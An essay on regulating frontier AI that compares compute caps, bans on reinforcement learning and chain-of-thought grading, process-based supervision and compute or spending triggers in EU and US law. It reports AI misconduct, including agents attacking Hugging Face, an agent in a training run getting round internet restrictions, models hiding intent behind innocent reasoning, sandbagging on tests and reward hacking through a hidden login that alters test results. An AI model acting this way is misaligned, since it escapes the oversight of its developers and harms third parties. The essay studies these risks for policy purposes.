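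It is hard to decide how much help from AI is too much. Casar described the 2026 House bill as addressing self-improvement without human input. If lawmakers took that phrase literally, a company could comply by having an engineer approve each experiment its AI proposed. A ban on any use of AI in training AI would be too broad, since it would cover DeepSeek's fine-tuning of V3 on the output of its other models.

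MIRI's treaty would prohibit the same research whether a person or an AI did it, but people could keep running existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models were not obviously capable of research that would advance superintelligence much. This judgement may be out of date. By June 2026, Anthropic was warning about models improving themselves and calling for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

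### Rules about a model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to rewrite a test. If reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write innocent reasoning and cheat anyway. OpenAI's post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls this kind of grading one of the clearest threats to monitoring. The company therefore tries to hide the reasoning from the automated graders that score a model's work during RL.

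This law would be one of the least restrictive technique bans. Companies could still use RL on models of any size, as long as the graders had no access to the models' reasoning. The ban might help people notice that an agent they had built was dangerous, but it would not prevent them from building it.

OpenAI accidentally broke its own rule in some of the RL training for its recent models by letting the graders, which are themselves language models, read the reasoning. The company kept the policy and said it was improving its internal processes. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of whether the mistake made the models harder to monitor. Even without such mistakes, the reasoning is imperfect evidence, because research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that it does not always reflect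 a model's real motives (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

A strict ban on grading the chain of thought would also forbid some process-based training, such as OpenAI's earlier work on mathematics, which rewarded models for each correct step in their reasoning. A company could comply by scoring the plan or code that a model submits for approval, but not its private reasoning.

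### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some RL training for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the pause applied to frontier models while OpenAI brought their training up to new standards for alignment, security and monitoring. Smaller-scale work continued, but OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold. It reported in *Path to Astra* in September that it had restarted that run on 28 August.

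Whether OpenAI's new monitoring rules apply depends on the kind of work as well as the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that they cover all RL training, and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring software should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff should then pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors. After deciding on 7 August that its newer Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the rules to every use of Astra with tools. In its own post, OpenAI said that many Astra projects would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, and that it would move safety and alignment work first.

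A wider pause followed in September, when an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks, often with software tools, in which a model practises and earns rewards.

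Both companies chose what to stop based on the type of training and whether a model could use tools, not on FLOP. OpenAI also considered the model's capability, so its rules resemble Cohen's combination of technique and capability more than a ban on RL. The pauses are weak evidence that the companies regard RL as too dangerous to continue, since they meant to resume it with better security. But the pauses do suggest that a developer can separate RL and tool use from its other work quickly enough to stop them in an emergency.

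### Large models that would remain legal

The main attraction of a technique ban is that people could keep building very large models for purposes that don't require an agent. A hospital might want a model trained with 10^26 FLOP to draft letters and answer doctors' questions. MIRI's cap would prohibit training it unless officials granted an exception, but Cohen's proposal would allow it if the model only imitated people.

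Cohen thinks such a model would be safe even if it were extremely good at imitation. Predicting exactly what a person will write next may take more than human intelligence, but an essay the model writes this way will be only about as good as the person's own. He would also trust imitators to supervise one another, because the group would resemble an organisation of people. He doesn't trust RL agents to do this, since a powerful agent that seized control could offer its supervisor more reward than humans would.

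*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* would draw a slightly looser line. It favours building models through pure language modelling, but accepts RL that makes a model more helpful without dramatically increasing its abilities. It would also allow larger systems that call a language model many times. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would try to explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

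The risk is that somebody will turn a legal model into an illegal one. Cohen says it is plausible that retraining an imitator towards a different goal would unlock superhuman abilities that it had been using only to predict people. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that developers already know how to begin. Post-training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would take 1,000 H100s roughly nine days at the speed MIRI assumes. A government that banned only the techniques, without a limit on post-training like MIRI's, would have to keep the weights of the largest imitation models away from anyone willing to retrain them illegally.

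## The case for minimising black-box end-to-end optimisation

A cap on training compute would permit a small model that a company has trained intensively to make money, and a ban on RL would still allow an enormous model trained to imitate, even if nobody understands how it works. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the RL methods behind modern chatbots, thinks fears of an AI takeover come mainly from scaling up black-box optimisation. He would like developers to use as little of it as they can to get their results.

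Christiano made this case in 2023, in a blog post arguing mainly that researchers should share more of what they know about the abilities of language models. The discussion in the comments turned to which kinds of AI a law should forbid.

### The 2023 exchange

In his post, Christiano called language-model agents "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". He hoped developers could use agents less capable than people to train trustworthy agents more capable than people, partly by having AI models score the work.

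The main objection came from a forum user called michaelcohen (*All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*), very probably the Michael Cohen who later proposed the ban on long-term planning agents. He agreed that readable steps were promising, but took this as a reason to avoid RL, because if readable steps can make a system superhuman, developers don't need a training method that gives a capable agent a reason to interfere with its own feedback. He preferred imitation learning, with laws against RL above some level of capability. He expected large numbers of imitators to help governments enforce those laws before anybody built an advanced RL agent, so the imitators would never have to compete with one.

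Christiano thought pure imitation would probably be too weak. He preferred process-based RL, in which an overseer scores each action without waiting for its results. He considered this about as safe as imitation, and guessed it would cut the chance of a crippling competitive disadvantage by about 30%. He also gave several reasons why "no RL" was a bad place to draw the line.

One reason is that developers can get reward hacking without RL. Suppose the law allows only imitation, and a company wants web pages that sell more shoes. It could have an imitator write a thousand pages, use another model to predict each page's sales, and publish the page with the highest prediction. This search will favour pages that exploit mistakes in the prediction as well as pages that customers like. The company could also train a model on old pages and their sales figures, then ask it for a page with very high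 sales. Or it could use expert iteration, which means keeping the model's best-scoring attempts, training the model to imitate them, and repeating.

The boundary between imitation and RL was already blurred in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. It trained the next version, text-davinci-003, with RL against a learned model of human ratings. Some researchers use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" for both methods, and others use it only for the second.

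Christiano concluded that a government would have to monitor every use of AI closely, not just training runs. This is most convincing for the company that picks the best of a thousand generated web pages, because it only runs finished models. Expert iteration does involve training, so inspectors already reviewing training runs could look for it if the law covered any method that repeatedly strengthens high-scoring behaviour. The argument also assumes that the substitutes are nearly as dangerous as RL. But the best of a thousand pages that imitate human work will still be something a person might have written, whereas long RL training can take a model much further from human behaviour.

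A limit on model size would not forbid these methods either, since a small model can also write a thousand pages. It makes sense to prefer a size limit if small models are less able to find harmful ways of getting a high score. That seems likely, but it depends on how good small models become.

Christiano was also unconvinced that banning RL would do much about deceptive alignment. Pretraining already optimises a very large network to predict text. If the network developed its own goal during pretraining, it might keep predicting text well because doing so served that goal. A regulator who takes this possibility seriously has to consider the network's size whether or not RL is banned.

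This led Christiano to his main claim, that "No big models" would be a much easier rule to enforce. He wrote that it was pretty much like telling developers to "minimize the amount of black-box end-to-end optimization you do", which he thought came closer to the real issue. The two rules are roughly equivalent only if model size is a good measure of how much end-to-end optimisation a developer has done. That was a fair approximation in 2023, when pretraining took nearly all the compute. It is a worse one for models like DeepSeek-R1, which rely much more on RL.

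### Small models, readable steps and judged actions

Christiano wanted developers to reach a given level of ability by building better agents from smaller models. He ties the risk of deceptive alignment directly to the complexity of whatever developers optimise end to end. A model that deceives its developers has to understand that it is in training, keep a separate goal, and work out when it can safely act on that goal. A small model that reviews ten lines of code at a time is probably less able to do this. If it needs the rest of the agent to carry out a plan, it also has to send the plan in messages that an engineer can read.

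Those messages also make oversight easier in general. Christiano also expected the models inside an agent to choose steps that a person would approve of. If such an agent were asked to raise a shop's sales, it would tend to reject lying to customers, because its models have learned what people consider acceptable. Its owner would not have to express everything that matters in a single number.

Process-based reward is meant to preserve this when developers go beyond imitation. Suppose a coding model could add a hidden login to a payment system and later use it to change the test results. If the reward depends on those results, training may reinforce adding the login because it led to a high score. Under process-based reward, an engineer reviewing that step would have no reason to approve it, and later success would not raise the step's score.

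Holden Karnofsky also wrote about this approach. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* says he got the idea mainly from Christiano. A version of it is now called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed in an interview with Filan (2025). "Myopic" means that training optimises only the present action. The overseer who approves the action can still think years ahead, so the model can learn to lay foundations for a long project if the overseer understands why they are useful.

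This limits the model to plans that the overseer can recognise as good. The post on process-based supervision suggests that this could make the model far less capable, and that it might be unable to do anything significant once AI is advanced enough for safety to really matter. Its author expects advanced AI to learn somewhat as a human brain does during its lifetime, so this objection may be weaker for language models, which start out with a great deal of knowledge from human text.

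Process-based reward still leaves the overseer as a target for reward hacking. A model could learn to write proposals that sound sensible to an engineer or an AI reviewer without being sensible. The commenter michaelcohen made a related point about overseers who discuss a proposal with colleagues and AI assistants before scoring it. By then the proposal has already influenced the discussion, which he would count as carrying out an action. He thought the method would be safe if the model remained short-sighted about the conversation too, but didn't know how short-sighted it would need to be.

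Christiano's plan includes a step that makes the individual models more capable. An agent that works through a problem in twenty model calls will often do better than a single call. The developer can then train the model to produce the agent's answer directly, build a better agent from the improved model, and repeat. This training is called distillation, and Christiano wanted to use process-based RL for it. Distillation also moves work from messages that an engineer could follow into the model's parameters. After several rounds, the model might do in one call what once took twenty, so the developer would have to keep checking that the remaining messages were informative.

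Christiano thought the models might not be competitive even with process-based RL, and he expected developers would eventually want to use some outcome-based reward in relatively safe ways. He therefore proposed keeping end-to-end optimisation low for a given level of ability. He thought the main purpose of technical safety work was to reduce how much people would have to give up under a policy.

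Other commenters doubted that developers would stop at readable agents. One expected more end-to-end RL on complicated tasks. Another predicted that once agents became commercially valuable, companies would face great pressure to improve them by any method and could lose the safety benefits. Christiano thought neglecting agents was also dangerous. If companies spent billions on larger models and only millions on the software around them, a small investment in that software could later produce a sudden jump in ability. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day in 2023, about half a day would be regained later, when he thought the time would be more valuable.

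### Whether to enlarge the model or change its objective

Christiano preferred a smaller model trained with process-based RL to a larger model trained only to imitate. He said he would quickly change his mind given some indication that process-based RL increased the risk of deceptive alignment compared with equally capable systems. He offered no experiment showing that it reduced the risk.

The commenter weakly disagreed. He thought moving from imitation to a new objective, even a short-sighted one based on approval, was more likely to cause problems than making the imitator larger. But he didn't think problems were particularly likely in either case.

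Cohen and Hutter defend large imitators in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and an AI that took over and let everyone die would be imitating them very badly.

The usual worry is that something inside the imitator might have other aims. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very good predictor may need an inner process to direct its attention. That process would aim to predict accurately, and controlling all the world's computers might help it do so.

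Cohen and Hutter reply that the inner process could have two theories about its choices: that they affect only the current calculation, or that they also change the state of a physical computer and can influence the world through it. Both theories fit the past, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect on its surroundings before it finishes. The first theory is much simpler because it doesn't have to describe how each possible choice would affect the Earth. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect the process to ignore the second theory and never look for a way to influence the outside world.

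Cohen's argument against RL also involves an agent with two theories that fit all its experience, but there he expects it to take the dangerous one seriously. Both arguments can hold if an agent does this only when the dangerous theory is not much more complex than the harmless one. "Reward follows the number in the database" is about as simple as "reward follows the shop's profit", so the shop agent has reason to test both. An inner process that has never affected the outside world would have to add a great deal to its theory. This is plausible, but nobody knows how to inspect a large network and confirm that it favours simple theories in this way.

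A preference for simpler models could also make imitation less safe. David Krueger has argued that planning as well as possible may be simpler than reproducing human planning with all its mistakes, so training an imitator could produce a superhuman planner by accident. Christiano has made another argument, which he considers only possibly correct, that a powerful predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that its data come from intelligent beings in a simulated world, who will insert errors when doing so gives them influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reject both arguments, and reply to Christiano's that a hypothesis without these beings would explain the same data more simply.

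### Four systems under three rules

To help judge the equivalence that Christiano suggested, the table applies MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, a ban on advanced RL of the kind the commenter favoured, and Christiano's advice to minimise black-box end-to-end optimisation to several hypothetical systems. The last column gives a preference, because "minimise" doesn't specify when a system becomes illegal.

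| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute cap | Ban on advanced RL | Minimising black-box end-to-end optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shop agent with heavy outcome-based RL | 2.9 × 10^23 | Legal | Illegal if capable enough | Discouraged, because profit is the only score |
| Very large hospital model that only imitates | 10^26 | Illegal | Legal | Discouraged, because the network is so large |
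| Software agent made of 20 small imitators | 8.4 × 10^22 each, 1.7 × 10^24 together | Legal if each run counts separately | Legal | Preferred |
| The hospital model with added process-based RL | 1.01 × 10^26 | Illegal | Illegal | Discouraged for its size, though its reward is safer than profit |

The shop agent has 3 billion parameters, and pretraining it on 3 trillion tokens takes 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The company then trains it with RL on 10 trillion tokens of its own attempts. Generating each token takes 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so the RL adds 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 80% of the total. The hospital model has about 910 billion parameters and trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Its process-based version adds 10^24 FLOP of RL. Each of the twenty small models has 7 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens.

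The compute cap and Christiano's advice give the same result for both hospital models but not for the shop agent. The shop agent is well below the cap, but its whole network was trained to increase monthly profit, and nobody specified how it should earn the money. Christiano would not have recommended this system, since he wanted small models and process-based reward together. The rule "no big models" leaves out process-based reward.

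MIRI's separate limit on post-training would close part of the gap. If the company started with a 3-billion-parameter model published before the treaty, its RL would use more than twice the permitted 10^23 FLOP. If it trained its own model from scratch, the run would stay below the 10^24 cap, though it would still need the inspectors' approval.

For the hospital imitator, the answer depends on what "end-to-end" means. If it means adjusting the whole network towards one score, pretraining counts, and the imitator involves far more end-to-end optimisation than the shop agent. Christiano's worry about deceptive alignment also applies to any network complex enough to hide a goal. But the imitator was trained to predict the next piece of text, not on whether patients recover. If only training towards a final result in the world counts, it involves almost no end-to-end optimisation, and the equivalence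 with "no big models" fails here too.

How a compute cap treats the software agent depends on how the government counts compute. If it adds up the compute behind every part, it would ban the agent at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, even though this is the design Christiano likes best. If it counts each run separately, a company could combine as many small models as it wanted. Christiano would also no longer prefer the design if the company later trained all twenty models together to increase sales, but doing so through twenty more small RL runs might not breach the cap.

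Cohen's narrower ban on long-term planning agents would change some of these answers. It could cover the software agent if its designers built it to choose plans over many months, even though none of its parts was trained with RL. It might allow the hospital model with process-based reward, which is never rewarded for the distant results of its actions.

### Readable systems and Scientist AI

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue for language-model agents that store their goals in ordinary language, so a person can look up what an agent is trying to do. But if the model that reads and writes this text is powerful and has a goal of its own, it could write the expected plans while choosing actions that serve its own goal. Using weak models reduces this risk, but critics doubt that many weak models can together do difficult scientific research.

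People who favour readable systems can still disagree about RL, as a discussion below *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* shows. The post opposes using RL to make models more capable. A machine-learning researcher replied with a thought experiment about finding remainders, such as the remainder when 6 + 2 is divided by 5. A developer trains a large model to give the answer at once. A small model can't do this, so the developer uses RL to reward it for writing out steps that end in the right answer. The two models become equally good at the task, but only the small one leaves a record of its method. The developer can test the record by inserting a plausible mistake and seeing whether the final answer changes, and can reword the steps to disrupt any code hidden in the wording.

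On this view, training a small model with RL can be a way to avoid a larger black box. A cap on compute would favour this approach, but a ban on RL would favour the larger model. The written steps are most useful as a record of the model's reasoning while the problems are hard for it. A more capable model may solve the same problems without writing anything down, so any steps it did write would be weaker evidence of how it got the answer.

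The post's author objected to comparing models of equal ability. He thought the priority should be staying below a dangerous level of ability, and he saw the weakness of systems without RL as an advantage because it would slow the field down. The researcher assumed that companies would reach a given ability one way or another and wanted them to do it legibly. Christiano's preference for small models with process-based RL rests on much the same comparison. If a law could hold AI at a lower level of ability, the case for allowing process-based RL would be weaker.

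Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed another alternative in their 2025 paper on the risks of superintelligent agents. One part of their Scientist AI would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty, so the system could estimate the probability that a drug is toxic without treating its most probable theory as certain. It would have no goals in the world. Its designers hope to use it for research and as a check on other AI systems, for example by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm.

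Scientist AI shares Christiano's preference for reasoning that people can examine, but it puts more weight on removing goals than on keeping the model small. The system might need a very large network to find good theories. MIRI's cap would then forbid it without an exception, though a ban on specific techniques could allow it. But someone could ask the system thousands of times which action would most increase a company's profit, and have another program carry out each answer. That would make a system without goals part of a planning agent, and there would be no further training for an inspector to find.

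## The case for using compute only as a trigger, or not at all

Each of the bans described so far would stop some harmless systems and let some dangerous ones through. Many people who work on AI regulation therefore oppose bans based on FLOP count or training method. Instead, some would use compute to pick out models for closer examination. Others would supervise the companies, restrict what finished systems can do, or leave development alone.

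### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, make the standard case for using compute as a trigger. They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because it relates to risk only loosely and through several steps. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean greater risk.

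They conclude that a measure as crude as compute should trigger only light, provisional duties. A developer who crosses a FLOP threshold should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. Officials could require a few precautions from the start, such as protecting the weights from theft, as long as the developer may drop them if the tests find no problems. The EU already treats large websites this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess the risks it poses to society, but the law doesn't limit how many users it can have.

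Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training and a cloud provider can check it. If the only duty is to register, a badly placed threshold does little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes the harm as some companies doing more paperwork than regulators intended.

Heim and Koessler also think that stricter requirements should generally come with higher thresholds. MIRI does the reverse by proposing to ban training at a tenth of the compute at which EU law starts to require risk assessments. Heim and Koessler worry about burdening companies whose models turn out to be harmless. MIRI, which fears a single model that nobody can stop, objects that a filter lets the training go ahead and that tests on the finished model come too late.

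### The triggers in European and American law

EU law is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, secure both the model and its hardware, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties end if the Commission accepts that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also impose them on a model below 10^25 FLOP whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case.

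The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose. Developers of those models have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of this paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

The rule for modified models is more lenient. The European Commission treats a company that adapts somebody else's model as a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the original training compute. The post-training that produced DeepSeek-R1 took about 24% of the compute used to pretrain V3. MIRI's treaty would forbid that work, but under the Commission's rule an outside company could have done it, and built a reasoning model, without taking on any of a provider's duties.

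The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, and the 10^25 figure remained. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Later that month it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. It was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and the requests do not mean that any company has broken the law. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

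California and New York set their triggers ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. President Biden used that figure in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model above the threshold, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither state requires a licence to train a model.

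A fixed trigger catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The European Commission must update its threshold when necessary, and *Recital 111* describes 10^25 as an initial figure. But Heim and Koessler show that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, since a given amount of compute now produces a more capable model. They also let start-ups and universities build such models, so a lower threshold would regulate many more people with far less money. A compute cap has the same problem, except that start-ups above the cap would have to stop training these models altogether.

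### Hooker's critique and what came after it

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), called the then-new compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, occur in much smaller models. She also thought researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

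Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% of the parameters. This compares size rather than training compute, so it is better evidence against Christiano's "no big models" than against a limit on FLOP.

Hooker's warning about inference compute has held up well. In September 2024, two months after her essay, OpenAI released o1, which does better on many problems when it uses more compute to answer. A trigger based on training compute doesn't count that extra compute. Post-training has grown too, although Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's criticisms and adds that a developer can stay under a threshold by distilling a larger model into a smaller one.

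Other parts of the essay are out of date. Hooker feared that thresholds might be "decorative" because almost no deployed model reached them, but if the forecast for 2028 is right, regulators may have too many models to examine. She complained that the laws did not explain how to count operations, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines now explain much of this. Hooker also did not persuade legislators to drop the thresholds. The EU kept its figure in 2026, and two American states adopted the one from Biden's order.

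Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a relative one. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5–10% of models on an index that combined compute with tests of the abilities that worried them. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median. Examining a fixed share of models would give regulators a predictable amount of work. But a ranking only shows how dangerous models are compared with each other, so if every new model were dangerous, at least nine in ten would go unexamined. The ranking also wouldn't work as a ban, because a developer could not know before training where its model would rank.

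Hooker and MIRI start from much the same premise, that nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do. Hooker concludes that a FLOP threshold is arbitrary, while MIRI concludes that nobody should train the larger model. Osogami agrees with Hooker that compute is a poor measure for agents, but concedes that there is currently no better way to evaluate a model for extinction risk.

### Regulating the company

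In September 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini. The smaller model was almost certainly too small for the bill to cover, but it beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, uses this example to argue that a law should target developers rather than models. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.

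Their sample wording covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They don't insist on that figure. A legislature could count only spending on computing, or cover any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP.

A spending trigger avoids several questions about which models to count. Suppose a company uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a successor that falls below the compute threshold. A law based on compute has to specify whether the successor is regulated too, what happens if human researchers made half of the discovery, and when an updated model becomes a new one. A spending rule covers the company whatever the answers are, as it does a company that builds its software agent out of twenty small models.

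Company-wide rules can also address dangers that don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage the software that monitors training, or a foreign government might steal an unpublished method. The incident behind OpenAI's September pause happened during a training run, before there was a finished model to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where American regulators often set duties by the size of the institution because its products change quickly, whereas drugs change slowly enough for officials to approve them one at a time.

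The EU has partly moved in this direction while keeping a model-based trigger. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Once a model poses a systemic risk, a company following the code decides who is responsible for overseeing, owning and monitoring risk and for checking that the system works, and gives those people enough money, staff and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out how companies should do this. California's revenue test also combines the two approaches.

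A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot, because so few companies are at the frontier and banking and labour law already have ways of treating related firms as one. They are more worried about dangerous models from smaller developers, and admit that they have no "very good answer". DeepSeek-V3's training run would have cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, roughly half a per cent of their $1 billion threshold. Research and failed experiments added to that cost, but a later company could avoid much of this extra spending by copying the published method.

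MIRI's limits start at sixteen chips because they are aimed partly at developers of this kind. A more basic difference is that a spending trigger determines which companies the government supervises but leaves open what they may build. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately don't choose between light disclosure rules and the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. Someone who wanted a compute cap could add one to their trigger.

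### Testing abilities and counting actions

A government worried about hacking could test whether a model can hack. Heim and Koessler agree that ability is a closer guide to risk than compute, but they think the tests are immature. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that it is absent. Companies can choose tests that make their models look good. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look.

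For supporters of a ban, the main weakness of capability testing is timing. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and forecasts of what a planned model will be able to do vary widely. Officials can still keep dangerous models off the market by testing them before release, but this is much less useful for preventing a dangerous model from being built. Testing at intervals during training would help if abilities grew gradually, and MIRI's proposed treaty would let inspectors do this. But MIRI wants these tests in addition to the compute cap, because they could miss a sudden jump in abilities or be fooled by a sandbagging model.

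Osogami's limit on consecutive actions does not require measuring an agent's ability. He assumes that designers can recognise and remove harmful individual actions, so the danger lies in long sequences that nobody has examined. He prefers counting actions to measuring their effects because an agent can record its actions, but nobody can observe all their effects on the outside world.

The rule's effect would depend largely on what counts as an action. Osogami's definition covers everything from uttering a word to moving a robot's arm, and an agent can do far more with a hundred computer programs than with a hundred words. The rule also has to specify what ends a sequence. If an employee can reset the count by clicking "approve" after every hundredth step, the agent could work for months without anybody understanding its plan. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the agent without a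 counter.

A deeper problem is that Osogami's rule limits how long an agent acts but not how far ahead it plans. Cohen's agent in the sealed room is meant to be safe because its horizon is short, but an agent that must pause after a hundred actions may still pursue goals a year away, and could use each permitted stretch to prepare for the next.

### Leaving development alone

Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former US energy official, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that governments can do little to restrain the development of more capable AI systems worldwide, and should stop designing policies that assume they can. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring or medicine.

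Koonin begins with verification. Making a nuclear weapon requires enrichment plants or reactors, which inspectors can visit and satellites can photograph. Even a biological weapons programme may have to order suspicious DNA. But a company training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips, he writes, looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather. He thinks a bedroom or a bunker could serve as an AI laboratory.

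Someone could plausibly run or adapt a published model in a bedroom, but training a large model from scratch there is much less plausible. Training 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the speed MIRI assumes, sixteen H100s would need more than twelve years, and finishing in about ten weeks would take roughly a thousand. Supporters of a cap can reasonably reply that an inspector could visit a site with a thousand of these chips, though it would be harder to tell what the chips were doing.

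Koonin also argues that countries keep agreements when doing so requires little sacrifice, but break them when it requires a lot. He cites climate treaties, whose signatories have repeatedly missed their targets, and expects compliance to be worse for AI because it also brings military power. He thinks democracies would comply openly while secretive states could cheat, and he calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication". MIRI shares some of this worry, which is one reason it proposes a treaty rather than a pause by the US alone.

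The deeper disagreement is about what a country would gain by cheating. Koonin treats a more capable AI as an advantage to whoever owns it. If MIRI is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, a government that secretly built one would lose along with everyone else. It would then have its own reasons to stop, but only if it believed this. Koonin notes that Niall Ferguson, a historian also writing for Hoover, looked at the history of nuclear arms control and favoured a rapid US-China agreement on AI.

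Koonin also doubts that voters would accept a long halt, because they would give up better cancer diagnosis and cheaper food as well as a weapon. MIRI's exceptions for particular uses are meant to answer this objection, but they don't cover benefits that come from general-purpose models.

He would have American developers keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and accidents, and open those records to a government body that could require fixes. He would also keep the United States in the lead, and spend public money on defences against AI-enabled attacks and on research into how models work. Internationally, he favours narrow agreements, for example against using AI to design biological weapons. It isn't clear that these would be easier to verify. Somebody could design a pathogen with far fewer chips than a large training run needs, and the best chance of catching them would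 probably still come when they ordered the DNA.

The Trump administration has been less willing than Koonin to impose duties on developers. By Koonin's account, an executive order of June 2026 invites leading companies to share models with federal evaluators, but rules out its use as authority for compulsory licensing or approval before release. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI. Some of his senior economic advisers had argued that companies should show a frontier model is safe before releasing it. The administration also wants to override state AI laws. It issued an order to that end in December 2025 and asked Congress in March 2026 for a single national standard, which could displace the triggers in California and New York.

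## Does danger rise with training compute?

Supporters of compute caps and compute triggers assume that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and therefore more dangerous. Researchers have tested the link with capability across many models. They know much less about the link with danger, partly because few developers publish how much compute they used to train their best systems.

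### Larger training runs and test scores

Models with larger training runs do better on most tests. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots scores against compute for two of them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP barely beat random guessing. Above that, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test, it adds about 17 points, though those results scatter much more.

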